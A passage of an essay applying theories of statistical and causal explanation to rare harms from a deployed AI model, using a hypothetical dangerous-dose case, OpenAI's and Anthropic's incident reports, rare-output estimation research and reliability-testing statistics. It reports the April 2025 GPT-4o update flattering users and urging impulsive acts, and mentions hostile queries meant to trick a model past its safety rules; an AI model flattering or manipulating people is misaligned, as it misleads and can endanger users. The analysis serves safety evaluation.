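Salmon's model starts from a question of the form "Why is this x, which is an A, also a B?" In the assistant's case, A is the class of queries, B is the class of queries that receive a dangerous dose, and x is Tuesday's query. A factor C is statistically relevant to B within A if

P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B among the As, and P(B | A, C) is its probability among the As that are also C. The explanation consists of three pieces of information:

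1. The prior probability, P(B | A) = p.
2. A division of A into cells C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ, so that every A belongs to exactly one cell, with the probability of B in each: P(B | A, Cᵢ) = pᵢ.
3. The cell to which x belongs.

Each cell must be *homogeneous*, meaning that nobody could divide it, even in principle, into groups with different probabilities of B. Salmon excluded divisions that depend on already knowing the outcomes, for much the same reason that Hempel added his "unless" clause.

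No two cells may have the same probability. This rule excludes the vitamin C explanation, because people who take vitamin C recover at the same rate as people who don't and so belong in the same cell. It also excludes the filter that makes no difference. A cell may be defined by several factors. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the streptococcus case, patients either receive penicillin or do not, and their strain either resists it or does not. Of the four combinations, only treatment of a non-resistant strain changes the chance of a quick recovery, so the other three form a single cell.

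Salmon concluded that an explanation is not an argument. An irrelevant factor ruins an explanation, whereas a valid argument stays valid when an irrelevant premise is added. An explanation may also make the event look less probable than before, although an argument is supposed to support its conclusion. In Salmon's example, a game uses two crooked pennies equally often. One lands heads on 90 per cent of tosses and the other on 10 per cent, so the prior probability of heads is 0.5. If a toss lands heads and turns out to have been made with the second penny, the probability of that result falls to 0.1, but Salmon held that the identity of the penny still explains it. If the players add a fair penny and it lands heads, learning which penny it was leaves the probability at 0.5. Salmon thought that this too explained the result, because the division into pennies is relevant to the game as a whole.

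Hempel's nonconjunctiveness doesn't arise in Salmon's model, because it depends on a high-probability threshold and the model has none. Nonconjunctiveness means that we can expect each answer in a week to be safe without being able to expect that all of them will be.

### Hostile and ordinary queries

Suppose the assistant's developer finds that 1 per cent of queries are hostile, meaning that the user is trying to trick the assistant into ignoring its safety rules. Hostile queries receive a dangerous dose at a rate of 9.01 in 100,000, and ordinary queries at a rate of 1 in 10 million. The overall rate is then

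0.01 × 0.0000901 + 0.99 × 0.0000001 = 0.000001,

which is the familiar one in a million. The hostile queries contribute 0.000000901 of this, so about 90 per cent of the harms occur in 1 per cent of the traffic. In thirty days, the assistant gives an average of 30 dangerous answers, of which about 27 are to hostile queries and three to ordinary ones.

This division partly answers the rate question, which the formula for the deployment risk did not address. Halving the rate for ordinary queries would reduce the overall rate by about 5 per cent, while halving the rate for hostile queries would reduce it by about 45 per cent. If hostile queries rose to 2 per cent of the traffic, the overall rate would almost double, to 1.9 in a million, even though the assistant had not changed.

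The division also matters for the event question. If Tuesday's query was hostile, its probability of a dangerous answer was about 90 times the prior. That is still less than one in 10,000, so Hempel's 1965 model would not count this as an explanation, but Salmon's can. If the query was ordinary, its probability was a tenth of the prior, so the explanation makes the harm look less probable, as the second penny does with heads. In Salmon's view the developer should give this information too. From it, the person who received the overdose learns that the harm was a rare failure in ordinary use, not the result of an attempt to trick the system.

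Salmon proposed a measure of how uneven a class is. It is four times the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the probability in the case's cell and the prior probability, which gives a number between 0 and 1. A random mixture of tosses with a two-headed and a two-tailed coin scores 1, because someone who knows the coin can predict every toss. The two crooked pennies score 0.64. The division into hostile and ordinary queries scores about three in ten billion, because more than 99.99 per cent of hostile queries still receive safe answers, so knowing that a query is hostile hardly helps predict its outcome. Developers who study rare harms with this kind of measure could easily dismiss a factor present in nine harms out of ten.

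### Screening off

Some relevant factors matter only because they accompany other factors. Salmon took the idea of *screening off* from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach to deal with such cases, among them a falling barometer that predicts a storm. A factor D screens off C from B within A if

P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C).

In other words, once we know that D is present, C tells us nothing more about B. The reverse need not hold.

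Suppose that 5 per cent of the assistant's queries come from accounts less than a day old. These queries receive dangerous answers at a rate of 14.5 in a million, about 50 times the rate for older accounts. The following breakdown of a million queries shows why a developer would be wrong to conclude from these figures alone that new accounts explain most of the harm.

| Type of query | Queries | Harm rate | Average number of dangerous answers |
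|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, new account | 8,000 | 9.01 in 100,000 | 0.721 |
| Hostile, older account | 2,000 | 9.01 in 100,000 | 0.180 |
| Ordinary, new account | 42,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.004 |
| Ordinary, older account | 948,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.095 |

New accounts have a high rate because they send most of the hostile queries. Account age makes no difference among hostile queries or among ordinary ones, so hostility screens off account age from the harm. Account age does not screen off hostility, since a hostile query from a new account is still about 900 times as likely as an ordinary one to receive a dangerous answer. By Salmon's rule, the explanation should cite hostility and leave out account age.

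Salmon allowed that a factor such as account age may have some explanatory value even when nobody knows what underlies it. A developer who cannot yet identify hostile queries may therefore reasonably report the difference between new and old accounts, as long as nobody treats this as the final explanation.

### Doubts about explaining single outcomes

If hostility explains the nine dangerous answers to 100,000 hostile queries, it also explains the 99,991 safe ones. Salmon accepted this consequence, though he knew many people would find it hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that his argument against Hempel could lead to a different conclusion. If it is arbitrary to say that a statistical theory explains probable outcomes but not improbable ones, perhaps the theory explains neither. It may explain only the probabilities, such as why delinquency is more common in some groups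 of boys than others. On this view, the division into hostile and ordinary queries explains why the assistant's harm rate is one in a million, but not why Tuesday's user received a dangerous dose.

The requirement of homogeneous cells is also very hard to meet outside quantum physics. According to the encyclopedia, probably no example from medicine or social science meets it, because recovery from an infection, for instance, depends on the patient's immune system, general health and much else. Hostile queries to the assistant almost certainly vary too, in skill, language and subject. And if the seed behind the assistant's random draws makes every answer predictable in principle, the only truly homogeneous cells have probabilities of 0 and 1.

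Salmon required real homogeneity, but he allowed more cautious readers to settle for *epistemic* homogeneity, which means nobody knows how to divide the cells further. Developers can meet this weaker standard, but their explanation may become outdated when someone finds another relevant factor. Hempel's explanations depended on current knowledge in much the same way.

### Correlation and cause

Salmon hoped in 1971 that statistical relevance and screening off would capture most of what people mean when they say one thing causes another. Events that follow a harm are a problem for this view. Suppose many users who receive an answer with a dangerous dose later complain. Queries followed by a complaint are then more likely to have received such an answer than queries without one, even among hostile queries. Hostility therefore does not screen off the complaint, but the complaint cannot explain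 the answer that provoked it.

Salmon met this problem in an example where a theatre company's leading man and leading lady both fall ill after eating spoiled food, and the company cancels the performance. The cancellation is further evidence that both are ill, even for someone who knows about the food. To rule it out as an explanation of the illness, Salmon imagined an experiment in which substitutes keep the show going whether or not the leads are ill, or the manager cancels it regardless. Under those conditions, the cancellation is no evidence of whether the leads are ill. But the experiment changes how the events come about, so its result is not contained in the previously observed frequencies.

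Even when one factor does screen off another, several causal explanations can fit the same numbers. Malicious users might open new accounts to avoid bans and then send hostile queries, or the anonymity of a new account might tempt people to send hostile queries they would not otherwise send. Either explanation could produce every figure in the table above. If the first is right, a ban on new accounts might hardly change the harm rate, because malicious users could switch to older accounts. If the second is right, the ban could prevent much of the harm.

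According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is a general problem because a list of relevance relations is often compatible with many different sets of causes, and the number of possible sets can grow greatly as factors are added. Salmon wrote in 1971 that he would have serious misgivings about his model if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms. He later gave up on such an analysis and developed a theory of explanation based on physical processes.

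## The causal view: an explanation must say what produced the harm or its rate

We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow on level ground from the pole's height, the sun's elevation and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the length. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow. Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions, yet few people would accept that the shadow explains the height. Salmon, who takes the example from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, thinks this is because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around.

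Statistical relevance has no direction either, so it could not rule out a complaint as the explanation of the answer that provoked it. Similarly, a developer who knows the harm rate can calculate the assistant's traffic from its average number of dangerous answers, even though the traffic helps explain those answers and not the other way around.

Suppose a storm follows whenever a barometer's reading drops sharply. We can then deduce the storm from the reading, but the reading doesn't explain the storm, because low atmospheric pressure causes both. Salmon's relevance model excludes the reading because, once we know the pressure, the reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the probabilities would show the same pattern if the barometer changed the pressure and the pressure then caused the storm. We reject that possibility because we know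 how barometers work, which we can't infer from the probabilities.

Suppose the assistant looks up doses in a database of medicines. When the database is overloaded, answers arrive late and the model guesses the dose. Lateness would then be a good predictor of dangerous answers, but sending the answers sooner would not stop the model from guessing. Similarly, sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but in Salmon's view nobody could explain them until Newton supplied the causal connection.

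### Railton: the mechanism and its chance

Citing a cause may still not be enough. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, thinks a good explanation must also describe, at least in outline, how the cause produces its effect. He considers an argument that predicts the storm from the falling pressure instead of the barometer. With exact figures, it might even let people control the weather in a laboratory simulator, but we still wouldn't know how falling pressure makes the weather worse.

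He calls his account of chance events the *deductive-nomological-probabilistic* model. It has four steps:

1. Derive a law from a theory of the mechanism: anything that is F has probability p of becoming G.
2. Establish that the case in question was F at the time.
3. Deduce that it had probability p of becoming G.
4. Add that it did become G, or that it did not.

Railton applies this to a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle. According to classical physics, the particle has too little energy to cross the barrier around the nucleus (about 4.2 million electronvolts, against 24.2 million). According to quantum theory, it has a small chance of getting through. From the theory, physicists derive a constant λ and the law that every such nucleus, if no outside radiation hits it, has the probability

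1 − e^(−λt)

of decaying within any period of length t. Railton gives the mean life of these nuclei as 6.5 billion years, so the probability for one year is about one in 6.5 billion. This nucleus had that tiny probability, and it decayed.

The theory doesn't let us deduce that the decay happened, so Railton adds this as a statement of fact. He denies that this leaves a gap, because an explanation should not make the decay look necessary or expected when it was neither. In his words, the account explains "why the decay improbably took place, which is how it did".

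The size of the probability therefore doesn't matter, as Salmon had also concluded. Railton's example is a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel's account can explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped at any particular place, even though it can only stop on red by stopping at a particular place. Railton thinks we understand all these results equally well, because the same mechanism produces them.

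Railton also replaces Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity with the simpler requirement that the premises be true. He imagines that uranium-238 nuclei come in two structural types with different chances of decay. The usual decay probability would still correctly predict how many nuclei in a large sample decay, but it would be false as a law about individual nuclei, since no nucleus would have that probability.

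The assistant's harm rate has this defect. One in a million is correct as an average over the traffic, and the developer can use it to forecast a month's total. But hostile queries are far more likely than ordinary ones to receive a dangerous answer, and no query has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in harm. The claim that every query has that chance is false, so on Railton's account it cannot explain Tuesday's overdose.

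Railton also requires the process to be one of genuine chance, with no hidden facts that settle the result, and this condition is harder for software to meet. Doctors observe swollen lymph glands in 99 per cent of cases of infectious mononucleosis. If some unknown feature of the patients determines who develops the swelling, then the 99 per cent only describes how common that feature is, and Railton would not allow a statistical explanation of any patient's swelling. Taken strictly, the condition excludes the assistant too, because its random draws follow from a seed.

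Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, argues that chances can exist even where the fundamental laws are deterministic. If she is right, the assistant's draws may have real chances even though a computer could replay them. But her argument does not show that an average over queries is a real chance when those queries differ in ways the developer can discover.

### Woodward: what would have made a difference

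In James Woodward's 2003 account, an explanation identifies conditions that made a difference to the result, meaning that the result would have been different if someone had intervened to change them. This gives explanations a direction. Lengthening a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by tilting the ground doesn't change the pole. Similarly, pushing a barometer's needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm.

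Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, applies this test to the quantum process that Railton used. Physicists can calculate the probability that a particle crosses a barrier, and the calculation shows how the probability would change if the barrier were higher or the particle had more energy. Woodward agrees that the calculation explains the probability, but he denies that the probability explains why a particular particle crossed.

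Woodward's reason is that the outcome does not depend on the probability in the required way. Suppose a radium atom decays despite having a low probability of doing so. It might still have decayed if the probability had been different, because an atom can decay or stay intact at any probability between 0 and 1. Woodward also suggests, more tentatively, that nobody can intervene on a probability directly. People can change how a coin's weight is distributed, which changes the probability of heads. Likewise, a developer who wants a lower harm rate has to change the model, the filter or the traffic.

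Woodward extends the claim to frequencies. Even if most radium atoms in a sample were very likely to decay within a certain time, he thinks that probability doesn't explain why most of them did. On this view, the weak filter and the hostile users explain why the assistant's harm rate is one in a million, but the rate doesn't explain why last month brought 30 dangerous answers. It doesn't even explain why the total fell between 15 and 45, though Hempel would have allowed that explanation. Woodward still accepts that observed frequencies are evidence about probabilities, so a total of 300 would be a good reason to think the rate had risen.

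Woodward accepts explanations of single events by their causes. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a patient with paresis would not have developed it without the syphilis. That explains the paresis, and the low probability of paresis among such patients plays no part in the explanation. Woodward then supposes that another cause, also present, would have given the patient a 10 per cent chance of paresis anyway, and that syphilis raises the chance to 35 per cent. We can no longer say that the syphilis caused this patient's paresis, because the other cause may have produced it.

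For many harms from AI systems, explaining a change in the harm rate doesn't explain a particular case. If an update raises an assistant's harm rate from 1 to 3.5 in a million, the update explains the increase. But it may not have caused a particular overdose, since the old version recommended dangerous doses too. To find out whether it did, an investigator needs something that connects that overdose with the update, such as a fault that only the new version has.

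### Whether high probabilities explain better

Woodward follows the philosopher Michael Strevens in calling people "elitists" if they think only high probabilities explain, and "egalitarians" if they think low ones explain just as well. Railton and Salmon are egalitarians. Strevens takes the middle position that low probabilities explain, but less well than high ones.

Mellor's *Probable Explanation* (1976) is stricter. Mellor accepts most of Jeffrey's and Salmon's criticisms of Hempel but still holds that an explanation must make what it explains probable. The probability must also be objective, because people's expectations do not explain why coins land tails. In his example, a coin's fairness gives ten tosses a high chance of including some tails, and this high chance explains why they do. Egalitarians would agree that the probability must be objective. A risk estimate that reports only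 how strongly an engineer believes harm will occur cannot explain the harm.

Strevens, in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000), argues from past and present practice in statistical physics that the size of a probability affects how good an explanation is. Physicists explain why a gas spreads through a box by showing that it is overwhelmingly likely to do so. The explanation would seem much worse if their theory made the spreading a rare accident. Strevens thinks egalitarians go wrong partly because they assume that all probabilistic explanations take the same form.

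Another argument for his side starts with a theory that gives a coin a 70 per cent chance of heads. If the theory explained tails just as well as heads, and if explaining a result well counted in a theory's favour, then tails would support the theory as much as heads would, which seems absurd. Woodward, who finds something like this argument in Strevens, replies that evidence can support a theory that doesn't explain it. Exactly 700 heads in 1,000 tosses would agree with the theory as closely as any result could, although the theory gives that total a probability of only 2.75 per cent. Likewise, exactly 30 dangerous answers in 30 million queries would fit a harm rate of one in a million perfectly, although that exact total has a probability of only about 7 per cent.

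The dispute is hard to settle for an alpha particle because physicists have nothing further to find. But when investigators' best account of a harm from a deployed system gives it a low probability, they may have missed a cause. They can often check by running the same conversation again, say 1,000 times with fresh random draws. If 950 runs produce the dangerous dose, something in the conversation or the system nearly guarantees that result, and the investigators can look for the cause. If only one run does, the original answer may have been an unlucky draw, or the conditions on Tuesday may have differed from those in the test. An egalitarian can accept a low probability as part of the final explanation and still treat it as a reason to keep looking.

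### How much causal detail is enough

Salmon's later theory explains an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it. A process counts as causal if it can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff while it flies. A shadow isn't a causal process because it doesn't keep a change in its shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Christopher Hitchcock's objection that the theory doesn't identify which features of a process matter to the outcome, even in a case as simple as billiards. A cue stick gives the ball both its motion and a smear of blue chalk, and we can't learn from a list of processes and collisions that only the motion affects where the ball goes. Similarly, a full trace of one answer from the assistant would contain a vast number of arithmetical operations and nothing to indicate which ones mattered.

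Railton answered the problem of endless detail with an "ideal explanatory text" containing all the causes and laws that bear on an event. The explanations people give are good to the extent that they provide information about parts of this text. The encyclopedia objects that this standard is too easy to meet. Railton admits that someone could provide such information just by correctly stating that the ideal text is more than 100 words long. A bare correlation would also count as a partial explanation, because it narrows down the possible causes. And if nobody knows most of the text, it is hard to see how the text helps anyone understand the event.

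Woodward's test allows an investigator to stop sooner, without tracing the whole computation, because an explanation needs to include only what made a difference. A claim such as "the syphilis caused the paresis" can pass the test without any law from which the paresis follows. What made a difference depends on the comparison being made. If people ask why the assistant gave a dangerous dose in response to Tuesday's query but a safe one in response to a similar query, the answer may be the unfamiliar brand name. If they ask why it gave a dangerous dose this week but not last week in response to the same query, the answer may be an update.

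This does not help when the relevant cause is unavailable, for example because the company has deleted the conversation or its engineers do not understand why training produced a certain habit. The engineers can still find out whether a change made a difference by reversing it, but they may not learn how it did.

### Two companies explain their faults

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

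In a first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin", but he compared OpenAI's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good report on a service outage. The follow-up explains that OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses with several reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

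The account addresses why the rate of sycophantic answers was higher in the new version than in the old one, but it does not include the rate for either version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, but nobody can calculate a rate from that without knowing how many answers were sycophantic.

Returning to the old version was an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it supports the claim that the update as a whole made the difference. It supports the claim about thumbs-up ratings much less, because it reversed every change at once. OpenAI reports that the changes, including those to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial individually and may have contributed to the problem only in combination. Separating the effects of just these three could require comparing as many as eight versions of the model,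 one for each combination. OpenAI appropriately called its causal claims an "early assessment".

OpenAI separately explained why it had released the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) concerns faults in the systems that run its Claude models and is much more specific. From 5 August 2025, an error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made the model choose words that did not belong, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. Around the same time, new code for choosing words exposed a bug in the compiler,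 the software that translates the code for the company's chips. The bug could remove the most probable next word from consideration.

| Fault | Comparison behind the explanation | Published share affected | Support for the causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | New version and old version | None | OpenAI restored the old version, but did not isolate the separate changes |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Wrong servers and right servers; before and after a change on 29 August | 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16 per cent in the worst hour | Anthropic identified the faulty routing and corrected it |
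| Out-of-place words | Before and after a change of settings | None | Anthropic reversed the change |
| Faulty choice of the next word | Before and after new code | None | Engineers reproduced the compiler bug, but not on Sonnet 4 |

Anthropic's misdirected requests are an unusually good example of explaining a rate. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong servers, which explains how the misdirected share rose from 0.8 per cent to 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI, so someone who used Claude through Google had little reason to worry about the 16 per cent.

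These figures count requests that went to the wrong servers, not harms. Anthropic does not report how much worse the answers were or whether anyone came to harm. The figures also don't show how many people the error affected. A conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to stay there, so some people received many bad answers in a row. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If every message had independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of this, a person would have needed to send about 45 messages to reach a 30 per cent chance.

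Whether Anthropic's account answers the event question depends on the symptom. A user who found a Thai greeting in an English answer can be fairly confident that the wrong setting caused it, because that hardly ever happens otherwise. This is like paresis, which has only one cause. A user who received mediocre code on the same day cannot conclude much, because Claude sometimes writes mediocre code when nothing is wrong. Server records could show whether the request went to the wrong server, but even if it did, the right server might have produced code that was no better.

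Anthropic admits that the three faults together looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on details as minor as whether debugging tools were on. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the company's tests missed the problem, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. If Anthropic had said only that a model that draws its words at random will sometimes answer badly, it would have made the mistake Railton warned about, treating a mixture of hidden causes as chance. An earlier notice, quoted in Willison (2025), was hardly more informative, because it blamed "a bug" that affected "a small percentage" of requests without describing the bug or giving the percentage.

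### Calculating a rate from inside the model

OpenAI and Anthropic worked backwards from complaints to causes. Railton's account starts with the mechanism and derives the chance of an outcome from it. For a language model, this would mean calculating the harm rate from the model's weights and a description of the queries, instead of sampling answers and counting the harmful ones. Researchers have tried this on small models.

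In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center sought a general method of estimation that treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think they are connected, and then corrects the estimate. They called such reasons heuristic arguments. Unlike with a proof, a later argument can overturn the conclusion of a heuristic argument.

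In the earlier breakdown of the assistant's harm rate, the filter missed one in ten of the dangerous drafts. Suppose the developer took this number from general tests of the filter. That figure gives the right harm rate only if the filter's failures are independent of the model's. If the model tends to make mistakes on the same unfamiliar brand names that the filter fails to recognise, the filter might miss half of the dangerous drafts, and the rate would be five in a million. The corrected estimate also explains the risk better, because it accounts for a cause that the two failures share.

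*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) tested two kinds of methods on language models with at most four layers, whereas large commercial models have dozens. The first fitted a simple probability distribution to the model's internal values and calculated how often it would produce the rare output. The second searched for inputs that made the output more likely, sampled them more often, and corrected the estimate for the oversampling. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and the second did best. The second method can estimate a rate well without explaining much about what produces it.

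In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small models to pick the largest number from a short list, studied how the models did it, and used what they learned to prove that the accuracy could not fall below a certain level. Checking every possible input would also prove this, but it takes far too long for anything except a tiny model and gives no insight into how the model works. The researchers found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that more accurate understanding led to better guarantees. The parts of a model that they could not explain weakened the guarantees, because a proof has to allow for the worst each part might do, and these allowances add up.

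To calculate the assistant's harm rate in any of these ways, a developer would also need to know what people will ask it next month, and nothing inside the model determines that. By contrast, Gross and colleagues knew exactly which lists of numbers their models would receive, and Wu and Hilton defined the range of inputs themselves.

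## What testing can show about a rare harm in large-scale use

A developer who cannot calculate the assistant's harm rate from the model's internal workings can still count harmful answers. On one view, a careful count is enough to justify a risk estimate, even if no one knows the mechanism. Engineers have long worked this way in *life testing*, where they run copies of a product under real operating conditions and record the failures without looking inside.

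A count includes failures from causes nobody has thought of, which a calculation from known mechanisms leaves out. A count can also be precise. For the earlier example of 100 dangerous doses in 100 million randomly chosen answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about 0.81 to 1.22 in a million. A hospital could rely on that figure without knowing anything about misprinted pages or brand names, as long as the assistant and its use stayed the same.

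Long use has also shown that some complex software is extremely reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. That record came from years of operation, but a developer who has to show before release that a harm is very rare may have only a test in which it never occurred.

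### The rule of three

Suppose n independent trials produce no harm. If the harm rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05  
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Three million harmless answers, for example, give an upper bound of one in a million.

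The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5 per cent of tests of this size would find no cases of the harm. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible the various rates were before the test.

The assistant answers 365 million queries a year. To keep its deployment risk for the year below 1 per cent, the harm rate must satisfy

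1 − (1 − p)^365,000,000 < 0.01,

so p must be below about 2.75 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 110 billion trials without a single dangerous answer, or roughly 300 years of the assistant's traffic. If one dangerous answer turns up, the upper bound rises to about 4.74/n, and the developer needs about 172 billion trials in all.

A service with more traffic would complete 110 billion trials sooner, but it would also need a lower harm rate because it would have more chances to fail each year. The factor of 300 is therefore the same for a service of any size. After one full year without harm, the upper bound is an average of three harms in the next year, which corresponds to a deployment risk of 95 per cent.

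When the target is 1 per cent, the expected number of harms is almost the same as the probability of at least one, but the two differ at higher risks. The footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* treats them as equal, which would give an impossible probability of 7 for a week of the assistant's traffic.

The rule of three assumes that the test queries resemble real ones and that someone recognises every harmful answer. If reviewers miss half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. Reviewing 110 billion answers at a minute each would take more than 900,000 working years, so the developer would have to use an automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would leave people with 11 million answers to check. A judge that failed to recognise a drug's brand name would be worse, because it could miss the same dangerous doses as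 the assistant's filter, and the test could then show no harmful answers when there were some.

### The argument from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

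Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to reveal a very rare failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought the cost of these systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

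They also considered *reliability growth models*, which predict a program's reliability from how quickly it has improved as engineers removed its bugs. Using data from six programs, they calculated that even if the past trend continued perfectly, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed before the predicted reliability met the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain hardly ever cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

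An AI developer has an advantage over makers of flight computers because it can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli conceded that testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They set such cases aside because a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second.

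In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive testing feasible. They thought the main doubts then shifted to the software that runs the tests and to the *oracle*, which decides whether each result is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone could demonstrate. The failure rate that testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required, so testing may support a given rate for one product but not for another.

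According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How much prior evidence can help

One reply is that developers usually have evidence before testing begins, because they know how they built the system and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini favoured this approach but reached much the same conclusion.

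They first considered an observer with no prior evidence who has watched a system run for a time t₀ without failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore one half. For a 99 per cent chance of a year without harm, the assistant would need to have already run for 99 years without harm. This is about a third of what the rule of three requires, because the formula averages over the possible harm rates, while the rule of three uses an upper bound on the rate.

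An observer with strong prior beliefs can manage with a shorter test, but then the conclusion depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but are willing to test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, they essentially have to believe it before they start testing.

A developer might base such a belief on its track record. If all ten systems it has built by the same method have met their target, a simple Bayesian formula gives the eleventh a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 per cent, chance of meeting it too. A one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is far too high if the aim is a yearly risk below 1 per cent. The formula also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

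*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses prior evidence more cautiously. Assessors need to state only part of what they believe, and the method fills in the rest pessimistically. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to self-driving cars, which would have to cover an infeasible number of miles to prove their safety by road tests alone.

Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the assistant can never recommend a dangerous dose, and will not commit to anything else. The most pessimistic assumption compatible with this is that the harm rate is otherwise just above the target p. After n harmless trials, the probability that the assistant meets the target is then at least

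θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−np)).

An assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident that the system meets the target of 2.75 in 100 billion needs about 107 billion trials without harm to become 95 per cent confident, only slightly fewer than the rule of three requires. One who starts at 90 per cent needs 27 billion, and one who starts at 95 per cent needs none. Reviewers of such a claim should therefore examine θ, the starting confidence, at least as closely as the test.

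Littlewood and Strigini point out that methods for preventing, finding and ruling out bugs make it more likely that a program has no faults, but do not imply any particular low failure rate. It is hard to believe that a language model has no chance of writing a dangerous dose. It is easier to believe that a short program that blocks every dose above a listed maximum has no faults, so a developer might do better to add such a program and argue for that claim. British guidelines for nuclear power similarly did not allow anyone to assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so in practice plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

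Separate mechanisms can still fail together, as the assistant's model and filter might. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions together improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

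### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful doesn't measure how likely a harmful answer was. Two queries may both receive safe answers even though one had a 1 per cent chance of a harmful answer and the other a one in a billion chance. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call these chances elicitation probabilities and use them to forecast harms too rare to appear in a test.

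They first convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is higher for riskier queries. They then use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. If the largest scores follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, the share S of queries with a score above ψ forms a nearly straight line at the high end of a logarithmic plot:

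log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

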